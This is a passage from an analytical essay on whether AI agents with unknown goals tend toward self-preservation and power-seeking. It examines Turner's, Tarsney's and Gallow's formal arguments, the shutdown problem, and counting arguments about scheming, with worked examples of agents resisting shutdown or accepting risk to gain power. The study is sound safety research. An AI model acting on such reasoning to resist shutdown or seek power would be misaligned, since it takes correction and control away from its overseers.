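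Chance causes a different problem, because a copy must match the original's probabilities exactly. In one version of the pumping example, compliance splits its probability 60–30–10 among three outcomes, and survival splits its 70–30 between two. No swap of outcomes turns either lottery into the other, so neither contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries they need for arbitrary discount rates as "hard-to-satisfy". They expect their theorem about long-run average reward to apply more widely, especially in regular environments such as a set of similar rooms, but note that irregular chance events can also prevent it from applying.

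If no survival plan is a copy of shutdown, a permutation-invariant prior doesn't guarantee that the agent favours survival, even if survival offers many more plans. In the earlier case, there was one shutdown plan with a certain outcome and nine survival plans with a hundred equally likely outcomes each. Swapping outcomes can't turn a certainty into a lottery, so none of the survival plans is a copy of shutdown. With independent normal utilities, survival was still optimal about 56% of the time. If these utilities instead follow the reversed exponential distribution, in which most outcomes are fairly good and a few are terrible, survival is optimal only a little over 42% of the time, because the certain outcome is usually better than the mean while each survival plan's expected utility is close to it.

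The copy condition is sufficient for a tendency to survive, but an agent may also favour survival when no exact copy exists. The condition is easiest to satisfy if shutdown leads to one certain outcome and a surviving agent can bring about several others with certainty. If shutdown could lead to many possible futures, a surviving agent would need a plan whose outcomes have exactly the same probabilities as those futures. It would have such a plan if, as Tarsney supposes, it could stand aside and let events unfold as they would have without it.

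## Does staying alive always leave more options?

Both the count of plans and the theorems about orbits favour survival because a surviving agent has more to choose from. In Gallow's game of Russian roulette, however, an agent gets more choices by risking death. It can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. As in Take or Wait, only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start by pulling the trigger.

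Suppose the agent can spin the cylinder at most twice. There are then five outcomes, since it can end up alive after no spins, one spin or two, or die on the first spin or the second. If we draw their utilities independently from the same normal distribution, we get these results:

| Plan | Chance of death | Chance that the plan is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | 0% | 36% |
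| Spin once, then take the safe option | 17% | 33% |
| Spin twice | 31% | 31% |

The safe plan is the most likely of the three to be optimal, because it leaves the least to chance. But the agent still begins by spinning 64% of the time, and its overall chance of dying is about 15%. If the game allows many more spins, the chance that the agent starts with the safe option falls to roughly a quarter.

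Gallow adds that a sophisticated chooser would take the safe option at the start more often than a resolute one. He gets this result by assuming that the resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan, which would make it very unlikely to choose the safe plan in a long game. If both agents instead maximise expected utility using the same randomly drawn utility function, they make the same choices here, as they do in any ordinary decision tree.

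### A safe option that ends all choice

The result depends on an unusual feature of the safe option. An agent that takes it is certain to survive but never makes another choice, whereas the other option gives the agent a good chance of surviving and continuing to make choices.

We can remove this feature by letting the agent choose between the safe option and a spin on each of two days. If it survives the first day, it gets the second choice whatever it chose first. With independent normal utilities, it now takes the safe option on the first day about 53% of the time, up from 36%. The agent always gets a second choice after the safe option, but only five times in six after a spin.

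The agent still isn't cautious. It takes the safe option on both days only 28% of the time, because under the prior being dead is no worse on average than being alive, and three of the four plans include a spin. So Gallow is right that a bias towards further choices is not a bias towards self-preservation. But his example counts against survival only because the survivor has no further choices to make, which is rarely true of an agent that stays switched on.

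The example also suggests that counting later choices is a poor way to measure what survival offers. Gallow points out that a future without humans might contain few choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. An agent that answers a hundred trivial questions a day makes many choices but controls very little. Expected utility depends on which lotteries the agent can bring about by choosing well.

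### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney builds his account of power on this idea. He models an agent's situation as a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, and each path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. The agent may randomise between actions. Each strategy produces a lottery over the final outcomes, and Tarsney represents the agent's options in a situation as the set of all lotteries it can produce from there.

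The agent assigns utilities to these final outcomes. Tarsney takes the observer's ignorance of its goals to justify three conditions on the prior:

1. The prior is permutation-invariant. (He calls this "symmetric", but it is not symmetry about the mean.)
2. Every region of the space of utility functions has some probability, however small.
3. The probability that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes is zero.

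He does not assume that utilities are independent, or that good outcomes are as common as bad ones. His conditions allow both the exponential prior and its reverse, once rescaled to his utility range of 0 to 1, so those conditions do not imply pairwise equality.

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches of a tree, and we have some way of ranking the situations they lead to. Tarsney calls a ranking *weakly* instrumentally convergent if, under every prior that meets the three conditions, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation under every such prior, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

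### Four ways to have more power

In ordinary speech, someone has more power if they can bring about a wider range of things. Tarsney offers four ways to make "wider" precise, and we can illustrate each with a small tree for the pumping agent. The last column assumes independent normal utilities for the three outcomes.

| Notion of power | If the agent is shut down | If it survives | Chance that it survives |
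|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The station stands idle | It chooses between idle and pumping | 75% |
| Interiority | Each outcome has a probability of 1/3 | It can raise any one outcome to 40%, which leaves 30% for each of the others | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | The station stands idle | It chooses between pumping and flooded | 67% |
| Permuted interiority | 60% idle, 20% pumping, 20% flooded | 20% idle, 60% pumping, 20% flooded, but it can raise any one of these by 10 points and lower the other two by 5 | 55.5% |

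Under *inclusion*, the more powerful situation offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that this ranking is strictly convergent. The larger set is never worse, because the agent can always pick what it would have picked from the smaller one. For any extra lottery, some utility function prefers it to everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar functions. By the second condition, these functions have nonzero probability, so the agent is more likely to prefer the larger set than the smaller one. In the table, the agent strictly prefers to survive when it likes pumping better than idle, which is half the time. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin.

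*Interiority* requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. The agent can then improve on any lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability towards an outcome it prefers, unless it is indifferent among all outcomes. The ranking is therefore absolutely convergent. The survivor in the table has only slight influence over the station, but with probability 1 that is enough to make it prefer survival.

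Such an agent would also accept some risk in order to survive. Suppose it values idle at 2, pumping at 9 and flooded at 4, so the shutdown lottery is worth 5 to it and survival is worth 5.4. If a failed attempt to survive would definitely leave the station idle, the outcome this agent likes least, the attempt would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of failure was below about 12%. This limit varies among agents in the same tree. If the risk is always of the agent's own worst outcome, every agent that isn't indifferent would accept a 4% risk, and none would accept a risk greater than one in six.

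The two permuted versions do not depend on which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. Under *permuted inclusion*, a situation has at least as much power as another if we can rearrange the outcomes so that it offers every lottery the other does. This is close to the copy condition that Turner and colleagues use. Tarsney claims that permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. For example, suppose one option gives idle, pumping and flooded the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while a second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option contains a copy of the first and one more lottery. But compared with the first option, both of its lotteries only move probability from idle to pumping, so the agent chooses it only if it prefers pumping to idle, which is as likely as the reverse.

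*Permuted interiority* rules out such cases by requiring the larger set to extend beyond the copy in every direction. Tarsney claims that it is strictly convergent. It cannot be absolutely convergent, because the agent may prefer what the weaker option leads to. For example, the agent in the last row of the table lets the operators switch it off because it strongly prefers an idle station to a pumping one.

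### An exception to the permuted results

In his claims about the two permuted rankings, Tarsney argues that under a permutation-invariant prior, a set of lotteries and any rearrangement of it are equally likely to contain the better lottery. This holds if the rearrangement only swaps outcomes in pairs but, as with the copy condition, it can fail if the rearrangement cycles three outcomes.

Suppose lottery A gives idle, pumping and flooded probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and lottery B gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If the ranking were weakly convergent, the agent would be equally likely to choose either. But if the agent values just one of the three outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one it values, it chooses B two thirds of the time, because B makes both pumping and flooding more probable. This prior violates the condition that every region must have some probability, but mixing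 in a tiny chance of every other utility function fixes that and hardly changes the odds.

Permuted interiority has the same problem. If one option leads to B and the other lets the agent choose from a very small region around A, the second option counts as more powerful, but the agent still chooses B nearly two thirds of the time. Both of Tarsney's claims hold if the only rearrangements allowed are swaps in pairs. The results he applies to survival are those for inclusion and interiority, which involve no rearrangement and so are unaffected.

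### When neither option is more powerful

All four rankings leave many situations unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of all possible situations can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it puts one situation above another.

His proof compares the power to prevent one outcome with the power to promote one. If there are n outcomes, the power to prevent lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the rest equally likely. The power to promote lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/(n + 2), leaving each of the others at 1/(n + 2).

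For the pumping agent, n is 3. Suppose the operators let it rule out any one of the three outcomes before they switch it off. The other two then have a probability of 50% each. If it resists and survives, it can raise any one outcome to 60%, but the others keep 20% each. Neither set of lotteries contains a copy of the other, because the agent can eliminate an outcome only by complying and can make one more than 50% likely only by surviving.

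An agent that Tarsney would call easy to please finds two of the outcomes perfect and the third worthless. It complies, because it can rule out the bad outcome for certain. A hard-to-please agent finds one outcome perfect and the other two worthless. It resists, because 60% is better than 50%. In general, the agent complies if the utility of its middle outcome is more than a third of the way up from the worst to the best. How often this happens depends on the prior, even though every prior in this table is permutation-invariant:

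| Prior over utilities | Chance that the agent complies |
|---|---|
| One outcome good, the others equally bad | 0% |
| Independent exponential (most outcomes poor, a few excellent) | 50% |
| Independent uniform | 67% |
| Independent normal | 68% |
| Reversed exponential (most outcomes fairly good, a few terrible) | 80% |
| One outcome bad, the others equally good | 100% |

A numerical measure of power doesn't settle whether to expect the agent to comply or resist. Tarsney considers a measure that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give each set, and averages the results. Complying scores about 0.69 and surviving 0.65, so by this measure complying gives the agent more power. But an observer who thinks the agent is hard to please should still expect it to resist.

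The result shows that ignorance in Tarsney's sense leaves some choices unpredictable, but an observer with more definite views about the prior could still predict them. Adding the symmetry that Gallow assumes would be enough here. If the prior is symmetric about the mean, the agent's middle outcome is as likely to be more than a third of the way up as to be less than two thirds of the way up. At least one of these must be true, so each has a probability of at least 50%, and the agent is at least as likely to comply as to resist. Reflection about the mean, which Gallow uses against the convergence thesis, therefore supports a prediction here that permutation alone does not.

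### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks predictions become more reliable for an agent that has a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power doesn't have to choose between preventing bad outcomes and promoting good ones. It can get its favourite outcome whether it is easy or hard to please, so no other situation can be better for it.

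Absolute power would also justify much larger risks. The agent that valued the three outcomes at 2, 9 and 4 would accept up to a 12% risk of its worst outcome to gain slight influence over the station. If survival instead gave it absolute power, it could be certain of getting the pumping station, and would accept up to a 57% risk.

No real agent could bring about every outcome with certainty, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline such power if its prospects were already very good or if gaining power required very large sacrifices. In a world where many agents limit each other's power, he expects gaining power to require large sacrifices and to rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life, so we may learn little about that world from the convergence results.

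Staying switched on preserves only the influence the agent already has or could later get. If a program can only report the water level, survival adds few lotteries, and a small disadvantage of staying on could outweigh them. But an agent that could come to control the whole water system would lose almost everything it might want to bring about if it were shut down.

### Can a survivor get what shutdown would have brought?

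Tarsney supposes that an agent that survives can reproduce the shutdown lottery by doing nothing. If so, survival is superior by inclusion whenever the agent can also bring about a different lottery. It is usually superior by interiority too, unless the shutdown lottery lies on the edge of the set of lotteries the surviving agent can achieve.

But an idle machine can have different effects from one that is switched off. If the operators plan to install a replacement that will run the station better, an old agent that stays on and does nothing may keep the replacement out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this as one reason continued operation may have no value to a system, along with the possibility that its task is already complete. The surviving agent could still get the shutdown lottery if it could hand over the station or switch itself off later. It might lose that choice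 if it had to lock the operators out of the control room to survive.

#### Irreversibility

An agent that stays on can often shut down later, but it may never be able to reverse a shutdown. This asymmetry is the best reason to think that staying on gives the agent a larger set of lotteries. The asymmetry is weaker if the operators might restart the agent.

Suppose shutdown leaves the station idle, while a survivor can choose between pumping and flooded. There is also some probability r that the operators will restart the agent in time for it to make the same choice. With V for the utility of the better of pumping and flooded, and I for that of idle, the margin in favour of survival is

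V − (r × V + (1 − r) × I) = (1 − r) × (V − I)

A chance of being restarted after shutdown shrinks the margin between the values of surviving and shutting down, but doesn't change which one the agent prefers. With independent normal utilities, the agent prefers to survive two thirds of the time whether the chance of a restart, r, is 0 or 90%. But if pumping is worth 9 and idling 2, raising r from 0 to 90% reduces the margin from 7 to 0.7, so a much smaller penalty for resisting shutdown would make the agent comply. If a restart is certain, the agent is indifferent.

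#### Cost and risk

A low chance of success also shrinks the margin without changing its sign, provided that a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off than if it had complied. If resistance succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends in the ordinary shutdown, the margin is a tenth as large.

The agent does have something to lose by resisting if failure leads to a different outcome from compliance. Suppose the operators respond to a failed attempt by scrapping the station, a fourth outcome with its own independent utility. The agent then resists 59% of the time if its chance of success is 50%, and 52% of the time if its chance is 10%. The figure never falls below 50% here, because under this prior a scrapped station is as likely to be better than an idle one as worse. To show that the agent would probably comply, we would need a reason to think it dislikes what follows a failed attempt.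 Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when success is unlikely and failure would be bad for it, and thinks the difficulty is finding a well-motivated prior.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that a slight preference can be enough to make an agent resist shutdown if resisting has no downside for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the lotteries that result, not about whether it has interfered with the button. The agent then prevents the pressing whenever it prefers the lottery it expects with the button unpressed, and presses the button whenever it prefers the other lottery, however small the difference.

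Thorstad objects that a request to shut down changes the agent's beliefs. If people urgently ask it to stop, that is evidence that carrying on could end in catastrophe, and many agents would then prefer to be shut down. An agent might also care about respecting the request itself. The argument from evidence is strongest when the agent can't avoid the danger by stopping what it is doing while staying on. If it can, the warning gives it a reason to stop but not necessarily a reason to be switched off. In either case, whether the agent sees the predicted catastrophe as bad depends on its goals, which the observer in the symmetry argument doesn't know.

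#### Time

Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, so a delay matters to them only if it changes which outcome they can reach. Delay can remove options as well as preserve them. If the replacement must be in place before tonight's storm, an agent that waits until tomorrow to switch itself off can no longer produce the lottery that complying would have produced. Complying and staying alive then each allow a lottery that the other doesn't, so neither is superior by inclusion.

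Time also matters if the agent doesn't compare short histories with long ones. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to extend the game. In one illustration, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game offers more coins. A conventionally trained agent often learns to press the button. An agent trained by Cullen's method chooses at random between the two lengths and collects as many coins as it can in whichever game it gets.

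A longer game gives this agent more options, but the agent shows no tendency to prolong it. Tarsney's results don't apply to this agent, because they assume a utility function that ranks every outcome against every other, including outcomes that occur at different times. Thorstad criticises the method because the agent gives up coins it could have collected, and the loss grows with the value a longer history offers. For an agent that does compare histories of different lengths, those extra coins would be a reason to stay switched on.

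## Does the answer depend on what utilities are assigned to?

Every figure so far depends on a list of outcomes, and someone has to decide which differences between futures make them separate outcomes. A permutation-invariant prior treats all the outcomes on the list alike. If we split one outcome into several and apply such a prior to the new list, the probability that self-preservation is optimal may change.

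Consider again the agent that can bring about any of nine survival outcomes with certainty. We draw every utility independently from the same normal distribution, as before, but describe shutdown in three different ways:

| Description of shutdown | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| A single outcome | 10% |
| Nine equally likely histories, and chance settles which one occurs | 1% |
| Nine histories, and the agent chooses which one occurs | 50% |

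In the second row, the expected utility of shutdown is an average of nine draws, so its standard deviation is a third that of a single draw. The best of the nine survival outcomes is typically about one and a half single-draw standard deviations above the mean, and the average is seldom that high. In the third row, the agent can choose among eighteen outcomes, and it is switched off in half of them.

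The last two rows describe different situations, since the agent controls what happens after shutdown in only one of them. But the first row could be a coarser description of either. One observer writes "the operators switch the agent off", while another lists nine things the operators might then do with the station. They agree on all the facts, yet the first observer expects the agent to prefer shutdown about ten times as often as the second does.

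They differ because independent utilities make the agent care about every distinction on the list. If the agent doesn't care which of the nine shutdown histories occurs, all nine have the same utility, and shutdown is best 10% of the time in every row. The figure in the second row also returns to 10% if chance splits each survival outcome into nine histories of its own.

Pairwise equality does not have this problem. In the second row, shutdown still has a 50% chance of beating any given survival outcome. When we merge several outcomes into one, we replace their utilities with a weighted average. Reflecting the utilities about the mean reflects this average too, so a prior that is symmetric about the mean stays symmetric. But merging can break permutation invariance. If we start with independent utilities for all eighteen histories and merge the nine shutdown histories into one, the utility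 of shutdown has a third of the standard deviation of the others, so swapping it with one of them changes the prior.

### States, final outcomes and whole histories

Suppose the station pumps on Monday and Tuesday nights and stands idle on Wednesday night. In Turner and colleagues' models, the agent has a utility function over *states*. It adds up the rewards it gets each night for what the station is doing. Unless it discounts later rewards, it doesn't care which of the three nights the station was idle. An agent with a utility function over *final outcomes* may care only about how things stand at the end. One with a utility function over *whole histories* could want anything, including a station that pumps on alternate nights.

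Tarsney regards a discounted sum of rewards as a fairly specific assumption about an agent's goals, so he allows any utility function over final outcomes. But he still has to specify a list of final outcomes, and his results don't determine how much of the past each one should record.

Turner's example of an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels for 50 steps shows how much these choices matter. The agent flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects the image. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can still produce any of 10,000^49, or 10^196, sequences of images, whereas dying leaves only one. If the agent's utility depends only on the sequence of images it sees, the theorem about copies implies that, for every utility function, dying is strictly better than flipping the second pixel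 under at most one in about 10^196 of the function's rearrangements.

We can compare three ways of assigning utilities using an image of four pixels. The last column assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the best.

| What the agent's utility depends on | Outcomes if it dies | Outcomes if it survives | Chance that dying is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last image, including whether the agent is dead | 1 | 8 | 11% |
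| Every image it sees | 1 | about 10^30 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| Every image it sees and every action it takes | about 3 × 10^29 | about 10^30 | 25% |

The first row also applies to a utility function over states if the last image stays in place permanently and the agent wants to maximise its average reward. (Turner counts all 16 possible images of four pixels, but only eight of them are possible at the last step because the agent flips exactly one pixel at each step.) There are far fewer last images than sequences of images, so the first row favours survival much less strongly than the second. Turner concludes that giving an agent a random utility function over everything it observes might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function.

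A more detailed description can favour survival less strongly. When we add the agent's own actions to the description, dying is best a quarter of the time, up from almost never.

### Why the agent seems to twitch at random

The agent in Turner's example can still choose a pixel to flip at each step after it dies. Its choices no longer have any effect, but they are part of the history, so it can have preferences about them. Each of its four possible first moves, including the fatal one, therefore begins 4^49 histories.

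We can pair every history that starts with the first pixel with one that starts with the second, and swap their utilities. This reverses whether dying is better or worse than flipping the second pixel, so each move is best for equally many utility functions in every orbit. The same is true of any two moves at any later step, whatever the agent has done so far. If the utilities are independent draws, the optimal behaviour looks random to an observer, who can't predict any of the agent's moves even after seeing the earlier ones.

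The agent still survives 75% of the time, but only because one of its four possible first moves is fatal. It would also avoid any other given move 75% of the time. With the larger image, it would die once in 10,000 times, which is also how often it would flip any other given pixel first.

This result assumes that a dead agent keeps making choices. That is convenient in a model where all histories have the same length, but a switched-off machine takes no actions. If we stop recording actions once the agent is dead, death once again leads to a single history, and the chance that this history is best falls back to about 1 in 10^30. The result is more relevant to an agent that stays on but loses all its influence.

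The result also holds only if chance affects every branch in the same way. Suppose an agent chooses to live or die and then presses one of two buttons. If it is dead, it knows what image each button will produce, but if it is alive, each button produces one of two images with equal probability. If we give the six possible histories independent normal utilities, the agent prefers to die 56% of the time, because living leaves more to chance.

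Turner's strong result in favour of survival also has conditions. The agent must care about its actions only for their effect on what it sees, and it must be able to influence what it sees if it survives. If outcomes are partly random, the survival histories must still contain copies of the history that follows death. The observer must also expect the agent to feel no more strongly about being dead than about any other sequence of images.

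The enormous odds depend heavily on the last condition. The highest of 10^196 independent normal utilities is only about 30 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the observer thinks the agent might strongly like or dislike being dead, and gives the utility of death a standard deviation 30 times as large as that of every other sequence. The chance that dying is best then rises from 1 in 10^196 to about 16%.

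### Can the agent care about its own actions?

Gallow argues that real decisions are grand-world, so an agent can have preferences about the acts themselves. It is hard to deny that such preferences are possible. People care about keeping promises as well as about the consequences, and many would choose not to run a company even if running one would bring them everything else they want.

Gallow's point also affects Tarsney's ranking of survival above shutdown, which assumes that a survivor can still bring about everything that shutdown would have led to. In a grand-world decision, the survivor can't bring about exactly the same outcomes, because every outcome includes whether the agent was switched off. Neither inclusion nor interiority then applies to any choice between two acts. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

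But adding this detail doesn't overturn his results. In the earlier example of inclusion, where shutdown leaves the station idle and an agent that stays on can choose between idling and pumping, the agent survives 75% of the time. If it also cares very slightly whether it is on or off, that preference breaks the ties, and the figure stays close to 75%. Even if the utility of an idle station with the agent on is independent of its utility with the agent off, the agent survives two thirds of the time.

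We can also let the agent like or dislike the act of resisting shutdown. In the example with one shutdown outcome and nine survival outcomes, we draw a random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and add it to the utility of every survival outcome. The amount is positive if the agent likes resisting and negative if it dislikes resisting.

| Strength of the attitude to resisting, relative to the other utilities | Chance that shutdown is best |
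|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Equally strong | 17% |
| Three times as strong | 32% |
| Much stronger than everything else | close to 50% |

The agent's attitude to its own act weakens the tendency to survive but does not reverse it. This agrees with Tarsney's conjecture. He accepts that if agents can be averse to seeking power as such, there is no situation in which we can be certain that they will seek it. But he thinks an observer who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences would naturally suppose that it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. In that case, agents might still choose more power more often than not.

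So Gallow is right that decisions are grand-world, but this supports his case less than it may seem. The original ten-outcome example, which strongly favours survival, can itself be a grand-world decision. The example of the twitching agent requires the much stronger assumption that the agent's utility for a history is independent of its utility for another history that differs in a single action.

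### Is a preference about every detail a goal?

Someone could object that a utility function over every detail of a history is not what anyone means by a goal. The objection comes from a different debate, about whether an agent that maximises expected utility must pursue anything recognisable. Rohin Shah argued that it need not, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 if the creature does what it in fact does in each situation.

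Such a function does not help us predict or explain anything, because we have to watch the creature before we can write the function down. If this counts as having a goal, then the creature would have had a goal whatever it did. Bostrom's thesis is about agents with final goals such as making paperclips. An agent with that goal values a vast number of histories equally, because they contain the same number of paperclips. It seems fair to exclude the twitching agent when we ask whether his thesis is true.

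However, the objection goes too far if it excludes every preference about histories. The standard example of irrationality in this debate is an agent that keeps paying for exchanges and ends up where it started, with less money. AI Impacts points out that an airline could boast of having done this to its passengers without worrying them. A return flight looks like a waste of money if outcomes record only where someone is and how much they have left, but not if outcomes also include the holiday. The twitching creature might similarly care about "whole delicate histories and relationships".

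What separates the traveller from the twitching agent is that the traveller's preferences have a pattern. Someone who enjoyed a week by the sea would probably have enjoyed it almost as much with one more cup of coffee. We can represent this by keeping the full history in each outcome and correlating the utilities of histories that differ only in small ways. That allows for Gallow's agent that would rather go on calculating, without implying that agents generally have strong and unrelated feelings about every keystroke. (Whether the prior should also favour simple utility functions is a separate question.)

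But this doesn't give us a number. In the four-pixel example, an agent that cares only about the last image and one that cares about the whole sequence of images could both have recognisable goals, yet dying is best 11% of the time for the first and almost never for the second. To get a number, we would have to know which differences between histories the agent is likely to care about, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of its goals.

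### The principle of indifference

This is a new case of an old problem in the philosophy of probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of equally possible cases in which it happens, divided by the number of all possible cases. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticized the idea, named it the *principle of indifference*. Under this principle, alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the classical approach seems especially well suited to games of chance, whose design makes the cases symmetrical. The two sides of a coin are an obvious pair of cases, but it is less clear whether we should count its edge as a third.

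The problem is worse when nobody has designed the cases. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* considers an object whose colour we don't know. If we have no reason to favour red over not red, the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. These probabilities add up to 3/2, even though the object can be at most one of the three colours. The same disagreement arises if one person treats "shutdown" and "survival" as two equally likely preferences, and another gives shutdown one chance in ten because there are nine ways to survive.

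One possible solution is to use the *finest partition*, the list that makes every possible distinction. Gallow's model does this, since his outcomes are complete ways the world might be. But if we also make the utilities independent, the agent cares separately about every detail. As we have seen, it may then twitch, or its choices may depend on coin tosses in an empty room.

If outcomes can vary continuously, there may be no finest list of them to count. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this in 1989 with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. He asked how probable it is that a cube from the factory has an edge of 1 cm or less (quoted in Reiff 2025, *The Cube Factory Paradox*). We are equally ignorant of the cube's edge length, face area and volume, but the answer depends on which of them we use. If we treat all lengths alike, it is 1/2. The faces can have areas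 of up to 4 square centimetres, so if we treat all areas alike, it is 1/4. The volume can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, so if we treat all volumes alike, it is 1/8.

The same problem arises if the pumping station controls the water in a conical tank that stands on its tip and is 2 metres deep. If the agent lets the operators switch it off, it can first set the water at any level up to 1 metre. If it survives, it can set the water at any level above that. We divide the possible levels into many steps and give each step an independent utility from the same distribution. If the steps are equal in depth, half of them lie below 1 metre, so shutdown is best 50% of the time. If they are equal in volume, only an eighth of them do, so shutdown is best 12.5% of the time.

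Making the steps smaller doesn't help, because the two figures stay the same. If we instead gave similar water levels similar utilities, the number of steps would no longer matter, but we would still have to decide whether "similar" means close in depth or close in volume.

Pairwise equality doesn't depend on how we divide outcomes, but it is vulnerable to another version of the problem. Suppose an observer knows only that each utility lies between 0 and 1. If the utilities are independent and all values are equally likely, the prior is symmetric about its mean of 1/2, and the agent prefers a certain outcome to a fifty-fifty lottery over two others half the time. But the observer could equally well have assumed that all values of the *square* of the utility are equally likely, just as we could assume that all areas of a square are equally likely rather than all side lengths. High utilities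 are then more common than low ones, and the prior is no longer symmetric about its mean. The agent prefers the certain outcome 19/36 of the time (about 53%) under this prior.

Van Fraassen's cubes are based on a paradox that Joseph Bertrand published in 1888, and philosophers still disagree about how to resolve such cases. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are exactly two strategies. One is to show that the wording covers several problems, each with its own answer. The other is to show that there is a single problem and work out how to pose it properly. He argues that the best-known attempt at the first strategy fails. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* concludes that the principle's validity is undecided, because nobody has proved either that suitable mathematical constraints exist or that they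 can't.

For the question about survival, separating the problems seems reasonable. What an agent would do if it cared about depth is a different question from what it would do if it cared about volume, and each has a definite answer. To get a single answer for an agent with unknown goals, an observer has to say how likely the agent is to care about each. That is a substantive claim about agents, and it cannot be derived from any symmetry among outcomes.

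## Is a symmetric prior the right one for real agents?

Gallow's case for a symmetric prior starts from the orthogonality thesis. He argues that if an intelligent agent could want anything, our probabilities should not favour some desires over others. Someone who thinks an agent is more likely to want the pumping station running than idle needs a reason, and the agent's intelligence isn't one. Without a reason, the observer's expected value for the agent's utility should be the same for every outcome, and the observer should think the agent is as likely to dislike an outcome as to like it just as strongly.

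A symmetric prior is reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about where the agent came from. But the orthogonality thesis only concerns which goals are possible, not how likely they are. Someone who knows only that a bank card can have any four-digit PIN should think 1234 and 8068 equally likely, but should think 1234 more likely after learning that people choose their own PINs. Real agents have makers, so anyone asking about them also knows more than the orthogonality thesis.

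Gallow expected people to disagree with his prior. He said in the forum discussion that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and that he was trying to be charitable to the convergence thesis. He asked anyone who thought it was the wrong distribution to name one that makes an agent's desires likely to favour power and resources. This is a fair demand to make of anyone who claims to predict survival while knowing almost nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow's own prior is sometimes enough, since survival had a 90% chance under it in the example with ten outcomes. But another critic in the discussion thought that Gallow should not have been talking about randomly selected goals at all.

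### Which goals does training produce?

This critic thought that phrases like "most goals" are arbitrary at best and perhaps incoherent. On this view, the only non-arbitrary measure over goals comes from the training procedures people actually use, and it is far from obvious that agents drawn from that measure would behave as the convergence thesis predicts.

The objection applies to Gallow as much as to his opponents. If "most goals" has no clear meaning, Turner and colleagues can't conclude anything about real agents from the claim that most goals favour survival, nor can Gallow from the claim that half of all goals favour any given rival plan.

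The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point, and its author gives an example in the comments. The author suggests that, of all the sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it is not hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs. To predict whether an intelligent animal has legs, we should ask how evolution works, because counting the possible animals without legs helps little.

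One commenter replied that we may not know the right space of possible agents, but goals friendly to humans would be a tiny part of almost any space we might choose. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but granted that such arguments give some evidence. The further they are from how people actually train these systems, the less weight we should give them. That seems right, and it applies to the symmetry argument too. Someone who knows nothing about training has little other evidence to use, but few people who ask about AI systems know nothing about how they are trained.

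Training doesn't give us a ready-made prior either. Developers know their training procedure in detail, but they can't tell from it how probable each goal is. They also use different data and methods, so we would have to decide which procedures to include and how to weight them. And to turn a distribution over trained networks into a distribution over goals, we need a way to tell which goal a network has, if it has one.

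Tarsney argues that results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to the claim that power is instrumentally convergent. A prior based on one company's training methods might predict that company's agents very well, but we would learn little from it about Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of final goals.

### Counting functions

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) tests this kind of reasoning on a case where we already know the answer. The paper criticizes an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument, taken from a report by Joe Carlsmith, is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high rewards, while a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. So there are more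 possible schemers, and we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument about arithmetic. Caballero and colleagues trained neural networks to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the others. One of these functions picked at random would solve about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems, but the trained networks learn to add.

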